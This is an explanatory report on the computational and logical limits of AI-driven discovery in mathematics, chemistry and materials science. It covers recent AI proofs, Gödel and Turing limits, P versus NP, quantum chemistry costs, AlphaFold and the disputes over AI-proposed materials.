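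In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that people needed 40 hours to write the proofs from one page of an undergraduate textbook in this form. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would have taken people 132,800 hours. OpenAI's system took 17, but that is elapsed time and the system can run many agents at once, so the comparison overstates its advantage. A reader commenting under the post estimated the computing cost at one to two million dollars, about a tenth of what the human work would have cost.

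Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November, shows how thorough such checking can be. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions: the formal statement must match Riemann's conjecture, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and every step must be valid. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, and several checkers by different programmers accepted the steps. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the fastest check took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that mathematicians are still reading a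 rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

### Questions that no program can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program *H* could do this. A programmer could then write another program, *D*, that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. *D* then does the opposite, running forever if *H* predicts halting and halting if *H* predicts running forever. Given its own text, *D* halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist. The argument makes no assumption about how *H* works or how long it takes, so it also applies to the idealised AI.

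Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that proof has a similar limit. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, he constructed an arithmetical statement *G* that amounts to "*G* has no proof from these axioms". If the axioms proved *G*, *G* would be false. So if the axioms prove only true statements, they cannot prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

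Turing's result leads to the same conclusion. If the axioms could prove that a program runs forever whenever it does, a computer could solve the halting problem by running the program while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never halts. Since no computer can solve the halting problem, there are programs that run forever even though the axioms don't prove that they do.

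Gödel's second theorem shows that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. This matters even for proof checkers. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes the axioms of set theory.

An idealised AI could add *G* to its axioms, but the larger set would have its own unprovable statement. It could also adopt stronger axioms that settle many questions at once. But no verifier can confirm that a new axiom is true, so choosing one requires judgement rather than search. Human mathematicians face the same difficulty with the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor refute. Gödel and Paul Cohen established this between 1938 and 1963, and mathematicians still disagree about whether the conjecture has a true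 answer.

### The Busy Beaver function

The Busy Beaver function gives a concrete example of the limits of proof. It concerns Turing machines, a simplified model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of *n* states. At each step, depending on its state and the symbol in its current cell, it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and either enters its next state or halts. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before halting when started on a tape of all zeros, excluding machines that run forever.

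There are (4(*n* + 1))²ⁿ such machines. With five states, that makes 24¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³, so listing them all is a search of only 46 bits. The hard part is deciding which of them never halt.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 the volunteers of an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no other five-state machine halts later. They wrote programs that recognise different kinds of endless behaviour, such as a repeating loop, and applied them until no undecided machine was left. They checked the whole proof with Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

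BB(6) is still unknown. In 2025 a contributor to the project proved that it is larger than a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, in which the number of twos is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. No computer could run a machine for that many steps, so the contributor had to prove mathematically that it halts. Another six-state machine, Antihydra, effectively starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to occur about equally often, so Antihydra probably never halts, but finding BB(6) requires a proof.

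No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run any *n*-state machine for BB(*n*) steps, and if it were still running after that, it would never halt.

For large enough *n*, the standard axioms of mathematics, ZFC, cannot prove the value of BB(*n*). In 2016 Adam Yedidia and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson built a machine with nearly 8,000 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot determine. Programmers have since reduced the number of states to 643 or fewer. Such a machine works through the consequences of the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC could prove that BB(643) equals some number *N*, it could prove its own consistency by checking that the machine runs for *N* steps without halting. Gödel's second theorem rules this out unless ZFC is inconsistent.

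The limit of what can be settled in ZFC lies somewhere between five and 643 states, and it may be much closer to five. The rule table of a 643-state machine takes about 15,000 bits, roughly a page of text.

### Proofs up to a given length

Since no AI can solve all of mathematics, a more sensible goal is to find every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* bits. Given enough time, a computer can do this by checking every candidate proof, because there are only finitely many. But an exhaustive search takes about 2ⁿ checks. All the operations in cosmic history would only be enough to search proofs of up to roughly 400 bits, or about 50 characters.

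In a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether there is a better way. He considered the number of steps, φ(*n*), that the best possible machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of length *n*, when the statement is the hardest one for that machine, and asked how fast φ(*n*) grows. If it grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. One could choose *n* so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible.

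This was an early version of P versus NP. The number of steps a computer needs to check a proof grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length, so the question of whether a statement has a proof of length *n* belongs to NP. It is also NP-complete, so φ(*n*) grows no faster than some power of *n* if and only if P equals NP. For proofs of 1,000 bits, a search taking *n*² steps would need a million steps, while one taking 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰¹.

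An answer to P versus NP would not by itself settle whether computers can find the proofs mathematicians want. If P equals NP, the running time might still be a polynomial of such high degree that the method is useless in practice. If P does not equal NP, some statements with short proofs must be hard to prove, but these need not be statements that interest mathematicians.

A short statement can also need an extremely long proof. No computer can calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, it could decide whether a statement is provable by trying all proofs up to that limit, and this would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. Some provable statements of a few lines must therefore have shortest proofs too long for any computer to store.

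### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP remains open, and mathematicians made flawed attempts to settle it even before it had a name. Levin recalls that in the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Sergey Yablonsky published what he believed was a proof that one such problem requires exhaustive search. Kolmogorov rejected the conclusion because the proof covered only one type of algorithm. Mathematicians later proved that search takes exponential time if every computer can consult a certain hypothetical "black box", and that P equals NP if they consult a different one. An argument that holds for every black box therefore cannot settle the question, which rules out many of the standard methods.

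The November proofs that VP and VNP are different classes are the largest recent advance. Complexity theorists had considered this problem a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns the *permanent* of an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the chosen numbers together and adds up the results. Anthropic's proof shows that any method using only addition and multiplication needs at least

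exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, where *c* is some positive constant. OpenAI's separate proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*, as the conjecture requires, but they grow slowly. If *c* were 1, computing the permanent of a million-by-million table would take at least 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, only about 250 for each number in the table. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, which in this case is a number with about 300,000 digits. The number of operations actually needed could lie anywhere in between.

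On 24 November OpenAI also settled how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The school method takes about *n*³ operations, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found one that takes about *n*²·⁸¹. OpenAI showed in October that *n*²·²⁵ is enough, and has now proved that no method can achieve a smaller power. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many experts had been extremely confident that the power was 2. Aaronson doubted this, but had not expected that proving the power is above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

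By that standard, P versus NP now looks more approachable. But both November results concern methods built from additions and multiplications, whereas a proof that P ≠ NP would have to cover every operation a computer can perform.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in the autumn of 2026, limits how far approximation can help with hard problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that for a range of optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than one standard technique provides is NP-hard. This weakens Gwern Branwen's argument that an AI can avoid NP-hardness by accepting approximate answers. If P does not equal NP, no fast method can guarantee a better approximation than the standard technique for these problems, although fast methods may still do better on most cases that come up in practice.

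### What the AI proofs of 2026 cost

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on the work behind one AI proof. The problem was whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models produce).

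*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates the computation used to find this and other proofs. The estimates are very uncertain because the companies publish little of the data needed. The last column of the table gives the size of the blind search that the same computation could complete if testing each candidate took one operation.

| Task | Estimated operations | Estimated cost | Equivalent blind search |
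|---|---|---|---|
| Solving an open problem (average of nine) | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | $110 | 64 bits |
| Writing a proof in Lean (average of 49) | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | $940 | 67 bits |
| Solving Navier–Stokes | 6.5 × 10²³ | $2.7 million | 79 bits |

By these averages, putting a proof into checkable form takes about eight times as much computation as finding it, though the two averages cover different sets of problems. For comparison, Binder estimates that a mathematician needs about four months of full-time work for one paper. All the figures for solving problems come from successful attempts, so they do not show how much computation open problems would take.

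The energy used was tiny on the scale of a civilisation. At the efficiency NVIDIA lists for a Vera Rubin data centre, 6.5 × 10²³ operations take about 9 × 10¹⁰ joules, which humanity uses in five milliseconds. Real systems seldom reach their listed efficiency, but even ten times as much energy would equal only 50 milliseconds of humanity's use.

Most results took far less computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release of hundreds of results, puts the average per result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot.

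To measure progress across the field, Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than from 1992 to 2025. They resolved the most studied problems at about the same rate as those further down the list. Two thirds of the list remains open, and six months is too short to tell whether AI will solve the rest as quickly.

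### Why the search was not blind

These budgets are much too small for blind search. At about 1,000 tokens a page, the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes effort were enough to write out fewer than 800,000 (about 2²⁰) complete proofs of 166 pages. The number of possible texts of that length has hundreds of thousands of digits.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is longer still. Sutherland lists the exported formal proof at 61.6 gigabytes, which compresses to 7.7 gigabytes, or 6.2 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is about 150 million times the 400 bits that a blind search could cover. The compressed size overstates the difficulty, since many steps in a formal proof are routine and better compression would shrink the file. But even if only one bit in a million represents a real choice, about 60,000 bits remain, which is still 150 times more than a blind search could cover.

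In *Superintelligence* (2014), as Williams recalls, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Even that would not be enough for a blind search. A civilisation using the Sun's whole output could test about 2¹⁶⁰ candidate proofs in a year if each test took a million bit erasures. That would cover every proof of up to 20 characters.

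The AI systems succeeded because they started with a lot of relevant information and found more on the way. They had learned from the mathematical literature, and Achille and Soatto's theorem shows that such learning can speed up a search enormously. In the Navier–Stokes project, people also helped them. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, which suggested that such problems were within reach. Its researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it does not. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for a fluid without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others.

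Alpöge likewise guided the search for the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started in a simpler mathematical setting and moved towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Neither project shows how much computation an AI would need without such guidance.

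Finding a proof is also different from understanding it. A day after OpenAI released its October results, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, compared the paper to the writing of someone on psychedelics. Lean had still certified the proof, which is enough under this report's definition of a solved field. But an unreadable proof does little to help mathematicians with the next problem until someone works out its ideas.

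### A thermodynamic limit on proof

Even if finding proofs takes so little energy, thermodynamics might limit how many proofs anyone can check and keep. Simas (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof*, argues that proving a claim, rather than just stating the right answer, requires keeping a record of the evidence. Recording each bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy is enough for only a finite number of bits.

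To turn this into a bound, Simas takes a task *f* whose input is hidden and uses *D*(*f*), the number of entries that any exact method has to inspect in the worst case. If the prover keeps every inspected entry as separate evidence, the proof takes at least

*D*(*f*) × *kT* ln 2

of energy. One of Simas's examples is a row of *n* atoms, each with its spin up or down. Recording whether the number of upward spins is odd or even takes one bit, but keeping evidence for the spin of every atom takes *n* bits. For a hidden table with 2ⁿ entries, the minimum exceeds the energy of a one-megawatt power supply running for a year once *n* reaches 114.

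The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that making a record uses energy. Landauer's principle applies to erasing a bit, and Bennett showed that writing one into blank memory can in principle take no work. Simas acknowledges that recording is not strictly erasure, but argues that the theorem needs only some positive amount of energy per record, for example to keep it stable. That is reasonable for real devices. Even in an ideal device, a prover who ran out of blank memory would have to erase something to record more.

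The other assumption, that the prover has to keep a separate record of every entry, rarely holds in mathematics. A theorem has no hidden entries to inspect, and a short proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, an argument of a few lines shows that the first player can always win at Hex on a board of any size. Simas allows for this by letting the required number of records depend on the type of proof, but for an ordinary mathematical proof that number is just the proof's length. At the Landauer limit, recording all 61.6 gigabytes of the Riemann proof would take about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ joules at room temperature.

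Simas also correctly concludes that no fixed amount of energy is enough to prove the answers to a task at every size. But this is equally true of easy tasks, because a fixed amount of energy isn't even enough to store arbitrarily long inputs. The theorem therefore has no bearing on P versus NP. It also sets no limit on the search for a proof, which takes far more energy than storing the result.

### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

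Even with a good verifier, a search can be slow and leave the main question open. One example concerns *elliptic curves*, which are equations of the form

*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*.

Here *a* and *b* are fractions or whole numbers, and mathematicians look for solutions where *x* and *y* are also fractions or whole numbers. A geometric rule combines any two solutions into another one. The *rank* of the curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions. Curves of high rank are extremely rare.

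Number theorists do not know whether ranks can be arbitrarily large. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. Nobody beat this until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun built on the same method to find a curve of rank at least 29.

A computer can easily confirm that 29 given solutions are independent, which makes the problem well suited to searching, yet raising the record by one took 18 years. Searching cannot show whether ranks have a limit, because it produces only a finite list of curves. Settling that question will take a general proof, which neither people nor machines have found.

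## Chemistry and materials: known laws, expensive calculations

In chemistry, as in mathematics, people already know the basic rules, and much of the remaining work is calculation. In April 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were "completely known" (quoted in University of Rochester lecture slides). The only difficulty, he added, was that applying these laws exactly leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble".

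The main equation, Schrödinger's, determines which energies a molecule's electrons can have for given positions of its nuclei. Chemists care most about the lowest one, the *ground-state energy*, because comparing it across different positions of the nuclei shows what shape the molecule takes and how fast it reacts. They aim for an error of at most about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call *chemical accuracy*. An error of this size can change a predicted reaction rate about fivefold at room temperature.

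### Why exact calculation grows exponentially

A row of *n* coins takes *n* bits to describe, but *n* quantum particles with two states each can take 2ⁿ numbers, because a quantum state has a separate amplitude for every combination of the particles' states. Each added particle therefore doubles the memory a computer needs to store the full description. For 300 particles, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

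To calculate how electrons behave in a molecule, chemists usually choose a limited set of orbitals, each with room for two electrons, and consider every way of distributing the electrons among them. A standard model of the metal cluster in nitrogenase, an enzyme that makes ammonia, has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to arrange them, and an exact calculation has to include them all.

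These numbers apply to a completely general state. If 300 particles are independent of one another, 600 numbers describe them all, two for each particle. Nobody can write down an arbitrary state of 300 particles, which takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, but a particular molecule may have a much shorter description, and practical chemistry depends on finding it.

### The band gap of a semiconductor

In a solid, electrons can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. The *band gap* of a semiconductor is the difference in energy between the top of its highest filled band and the bottom of its lowest empty one. It determines which light a solar cell can absorb and what colour an LED emits. An LED with a gap of 2.0 electronvolts glows orange-red and one with 2.2 glows yellow-green, so a 10% error in a calculated gap can predict the wrong colour.

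Solving the equation directly is hopeless. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the full state has 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, amplitudes.

*Density functional theory*, which Walter Kohn and colleagues developed in the 1960s, avoids this. They proved that the ground-state energy depends only on the density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 numbers to store on the same grid. But nobody knows the exact formula that turns the density into an energy. The simplest substitute, the *local density approximation* (LDA), treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It is fast, but often gives a band gap of half the measured value or less.

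A more accurate method, GW, calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, accounting for how the other electrons rearrange around it. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for LDA. The table assumes a 128-core computer that takes a minute to run an LDA calculation with 100 electrons.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
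| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The fast versions of GW still get some band gaps wrong by 20% or more. In calculations that Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published in 2006, a more thorough version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond, which has a very simple crystal structure. Neither method guarantees a maximum error for a new material. An idealised AI would use the best possible approximation, but nobody knows how accurate that could be for a given amount of computation.

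Rough calculations are still useful for screening. A quick one can discard 90% of a list of candidate materials, leaving fewer for more demanding calculations and laboratory tests. Predicting the band gap of a real piece of silicon takes more than an exact solution for the ideal crystal, because the gap also depends on temperature and impurities, which researchers have to measure.

### QMA: hard even for quantum computers

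Complexity theorists have studied whether a better method could find every ground state. The relevant problem class is *QMA* (quantum Merlin–Arthur), the quantum counterpart of NP. A yes-or-no problem is in QMA if every yes answer has a proof, in the form of a quantum state, that a quantum computer can check in polynomial time with a high chance of being right. *Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* (2026) describes such proofs as hints from an outside source. The class is named after the wizard Merlin, who supplies the proof, and King Arthur, who checks it.

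A quantum computer can confirm that a system has a state with energy below a given value if it receives such a state, because it can measure the state's energy. Finding the state may be far harder. Alexei Kitaev proved that deciding whether such a state exists is QMA-complete in general, so a fast method for it would solve every problem in QMA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a quantum computer can check quickly when given a suitable quantum state. The problem remains QMA-hard for electrons in a fixed set of orbitals. *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling* (Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent claimed proof that it is also QMA-hard for arbitrary arrangements of nuclei without that restriction.

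*Position* (2026), which argues for machine learning in quantum chemistry, concludes that even quantum computers will probably not solve the general problem exactly. That conclusion assumes that quantum computers cannot solve every problem in QMA efficiently, which is widely believed but unproved.

### Why real molecules are easier

A theorem about arbitrary arrangements of nuclei covers the worst case, so it does not show that water or aspirin is hard to calculate. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, argues that the matter chemists study is mostly far from that case. Quantum correlations between electrons usually fade with distance, which is why chemists can think about one end of a molecule without knowing exactly what is at the other. The known hard cases include *spin glasses*, materials whose magnetic atoms interact in conflicting ways. If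 each pair of neighbours has its lowest energy when the two atoms point in opposite directions, three atoms in a triangle cannot all point opposite to one another. A large network of such conflicts can have an enormous number of states with nearly equal energy. Chan says that spin glasses are not typical of chemistry.

Temperature matters too, since chemists never work at absolute zero. If a material would take longer than the age of the universe to settle into its ground state, it will be in some other state when anyone measures it, so its exact ground-state energy has little bearing on the experiment. Chan presents all this as a chemist's intuition and acknowledges that proving it is notoriously difficult.

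The success of approximate methods supports Chan. Chemists call one of them, CCSD(T), the "gold standard". It starts with electrons that move independently, then adds corrections for pairs and, approximately, for groups of three. Its computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of orbitals, so doubling a molecule's size multiplies the time by 128. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a version that ignores most correlations between distant electrons. For chains of carbon and hydrogen, its computing time seemed to grow only in proportion to their length, and the error per carbon atom stayed constant.

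These methods work best when electrons are only weakly correlated, which Leimkuhler and colleagues say is true of most molecules. Clusters of metal atoms with many unpaired electrons, which occur in some enzymes, are much harder to model.

### The dispute over quantum computers

A quantum computer with 300 error-corrected qubits could hold the state of 300 two-state particles directly, without listing 2³⁰⁰ numbers. The exponential speedup for chemistry that many people have inferred from this depends on the starting state. The computer could measure a molecule's energy in polynomial time, but it must start in a state that resembles the ground state, because the chance that a run returns the ground-state energy equals the *weight* of the ground state in the starting state.

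This weight can shrink exponentially as the molecule grows. If a molecule consists of 100 independent fragments and the starting state has a weight of 0.9 in each, the total weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, and the computer needs about 38,000 runs. With 200 fragments, it needs about 1.4 billion.

For the nitrogenase cluster, Lee and colleagues found that the best simple starting state had a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. Ordinary computers can prepare better ones, but a method that can do that may also be able to calculate the energy, which would make the quantum computer unnecessary. Another approach starts with a simpler system and slowly changes it into the real one. In a small two-iron cluster, the time this took varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting system. Lee and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry, but stressed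 that they had not proved there is none.

Smaller gains are more plausible. Chan and J. Chen argue in *Framework for Robust Quantum Speedups in Practical Correlated Electronic Structure and Dynamics* (2025) that quantum computers could speed up calculations on molecules that ordinary methods already handle well. For weakly correlated molecules, Leimkuhler and colleagues designed a quantum algorithm in which the work grows roughly as *n*⁴·⁸ with the size of the molecule, *n*, so doubling the molecule multiplies the work by 28 instead of 128. The algorithm also guarantees a bound on the error, provided the energy gap above the ground state does not shrink as the molecule grows. But on the machines they consider, one step of the simulation would take between 71 seconds and 25 minutes for a small model with room for 40 electrons, and a full calculation needs many steps.

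### The nitrogenase cofactor

The enzyme nitrogenase lets bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The reaction takes place at the enzyme's iron–molybdenum cofactor, FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. Designers of quantum algorithms have long used FeMoco as a test case. For a 54-orbital model, *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) reports that better algorithms cut the estimated number of elementary quantum operations from about 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10⁸. For the larger 76-orbital model, *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) uses an estimate of 1,459 error-corrected qubits and about a billion operations of a more complex type.

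Each error-corrected qubit consists of many physical ones, and how many depends on the hardware. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate that the larger model would need 7,462 physical qubits and 3.3 days, and the smaller one 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours. Their employer, Alice & Bob, develops "cat qubits", which are designed to hardly ever flip between 0 and 1. The estimates treat such flips as negligible, which requires an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. At 10⁻¹¹, the smaller model would need around 12,000 qubits. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) assume trapped ions instead and estimate 15.7 million physical qubits and 1.4 days for the larger model.

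Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, have meanwhile used ordinary computers to estimate the energy of the 76-orbital model to within about 1.25 kilocalories per mole. They realised that the cluster has many competing states, each of them fairly simple. There are 35 ways to orient the magnetism of the metal atoms, 18 ways to assign charges to the iron atoms, and 5³ ways to place three extra electrons, for a total of 78,750 starting points. They ranked these with fast methods and applied the most accurate methods only to the best few. Two quite different methods then agreed to within 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

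Both results relied on extrapolation, which has no formal error bound. The calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, equivalent to less than a minute of ideal use of Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Without extrapolation, one of the methods would need an estimated 22.9 hours on Frontier, compared with a recent estimate of 8.6 hours on a quantum computer.

The same insight would help a quantum computer by providing a simple starting state. That state has an overlap of about 0.45 with the group of states closest to the lowest energy, not with the ground state alone. This fits Lee and colleagues' argument that whatever makes a calculation easy on a quantum computer tends to make it feasible on an ordinary one too. Chan is an author of both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

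Koh and colleagues, a different group, reached a similar conclusion about cost. They compared the costs of quantum and ordinary computing for seven molecular models, assuming that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, today's price for a machine with 36 qubits. Ordinary computing was still cheaper for six of the models. The result for the seventh, FeMoco, was unclear because the quantum computer's break-even price ranged from $721 to $12,114 an hour, depending on how they extrapolated the cost of the ordinary calculation.

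They also found that some published energies for a drug-metabolising enzyme were up to 20 kilocalories per mole too high, even though the calculations had appeared to settle on an answer. With these methods, finding a lower-energy state proves that an earlier answer was too high, but no simple test shows that a calculation has reached the lowest energy, so chemists have much less certainty than mathematicians who use a proof checker.

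Chan points out that to explain how nitrogenase works, chemists need to know where nitrogen and protons attach and what happens at each step, which means modelling a few hundred atoms in motion. The exact ground-state energy alone would not tell them this. Calculating how tightly a drug binds to a protein raises a similar problem because it takes about 10⁸ successive energy calculations. To finish in a day, a computer must do each one in about a millisecond.

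### Listing every drug-like molecule

Estimates of the number of molecules that could serve as drugs range from about 10³³ to 10⁶⁰. Pavel Polishchuk and colleagues extrapolated the lower figure in 2013 from a computer-generated list of 166 billion small molecules. The higher figure is a rough calculation made by Regine Bohacek and colleagues in 1996. Specifying one molecule among that many takes about 110 bits at the lower estimate and 199 at the higher.

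The table applies the Landauer limit at 300 K to checking every molecule once. A million bit erasures per molecule would be enough for a crude scoring rule, and 10¹⁵ would be enough for a modest quantum-chemical calculation.

| Molecules | Erasures for each | Least energy (joules) | Time needed to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 10⁶ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | humanity: 42 hours |
| 10³³ | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | Type II civilisation: 29 seconds |
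| 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁴⁵ | Type III: 90 years |
| 10⁶⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁵⁴ | Type III: 90 billion years |

With present-day logic gates, even the first row would take about 1,100 years of the world's energy supply. Storage is another obstacle. At one silicon atom per bit, a table with one yes-or-no answer for each of 10³³ molecules would weigh about 47,000 tonnes, and a table for 10⁶⁰ molecules would weigh as much as 23,000 Suns.

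Like other answers found by brute force, such a table would also not help answer the next question, since a different test would require checking all the molecules again. A chemist who understands why acids give up protons can say something useful about molecules that are not on any list.

A search can find a good molecule without listing every possible one. If one molecule in a billion would do the job, a random sample of a few billion will probably contain one, whether the whole space has 10³³ members or 10⁶⁰. The difficulty depends on how common good molecules are and how well the search can favour them. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, gives the example of halicin, an abandoned diabetes drug. In 2019 Regina Barzilay's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a neural network to search a digital library and found within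 hours that halicin might be an antibiotic, and it turned out to kill drug-resistant bacteria.

### AlphaFold

AI's best-known success in this area is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what it does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Yet many proteins fold within seconds, so they cannot be passing through every shape. Evolution has also favoured chains that fold reliably, which makes natural proteins easier to predict than arbitrary chains.

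AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The first version, in 2018, was the best in the world but too inaccurate to be useful. In a 2020 contest that used structures the entrants had not seen, AlphaFold 2 was nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements for most proteins. According to Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, AlphaFold's public database now covers more than 200 million proteins, and more than three million scientists have used it.

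AlphaFold does this without solving Schrödinger's equation. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists measured over five decades, and from the sequences of related proteins. Measuring one structure could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Duraisamy guesses in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that the training data represent 100,000 years of work by doctoral students. He also cites a claim by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that AlphaFold did a billion years of such work in one year. If both figures are right, each year of work on the training data saved 10,000 years, although nobody would have measured most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted.

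A predicted structure shows a protein in one fixed shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but Kohli lists how proteins change shape and what they do as open research questions. Few of these questions have experimental data as extensive and uniform as AlphaFold's training data, so similar success may first require decades of measurement or much faster instruments.

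### AI-proposed materials and automated laboratories

Materials scientists can produce training data more easily, because they can use density functional theory to estimate whether a crystal is stable. DeepMind trained GNoME on about 48,000 known stable materials. In 2023, the model proposed 2.2 million new crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of scientific progress.

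That figure depends on what counts as a discovery. When GNoME proposed a complete crystal structure, more than 80% of its predictions of stability were correct, compared with about 1% in earlier work. However, the test was another calculation. By publication, other researchers had independently made 736 of the materials. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the proposals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the proposals were small variations on known materials.

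Automated laboratories have met the same objection. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, the product was probably a known compound in which two metals share the same sites at random. In the predicted structures the metals alternate in a regular pattern, so the software mistook a known disordered material for a new ordered one.

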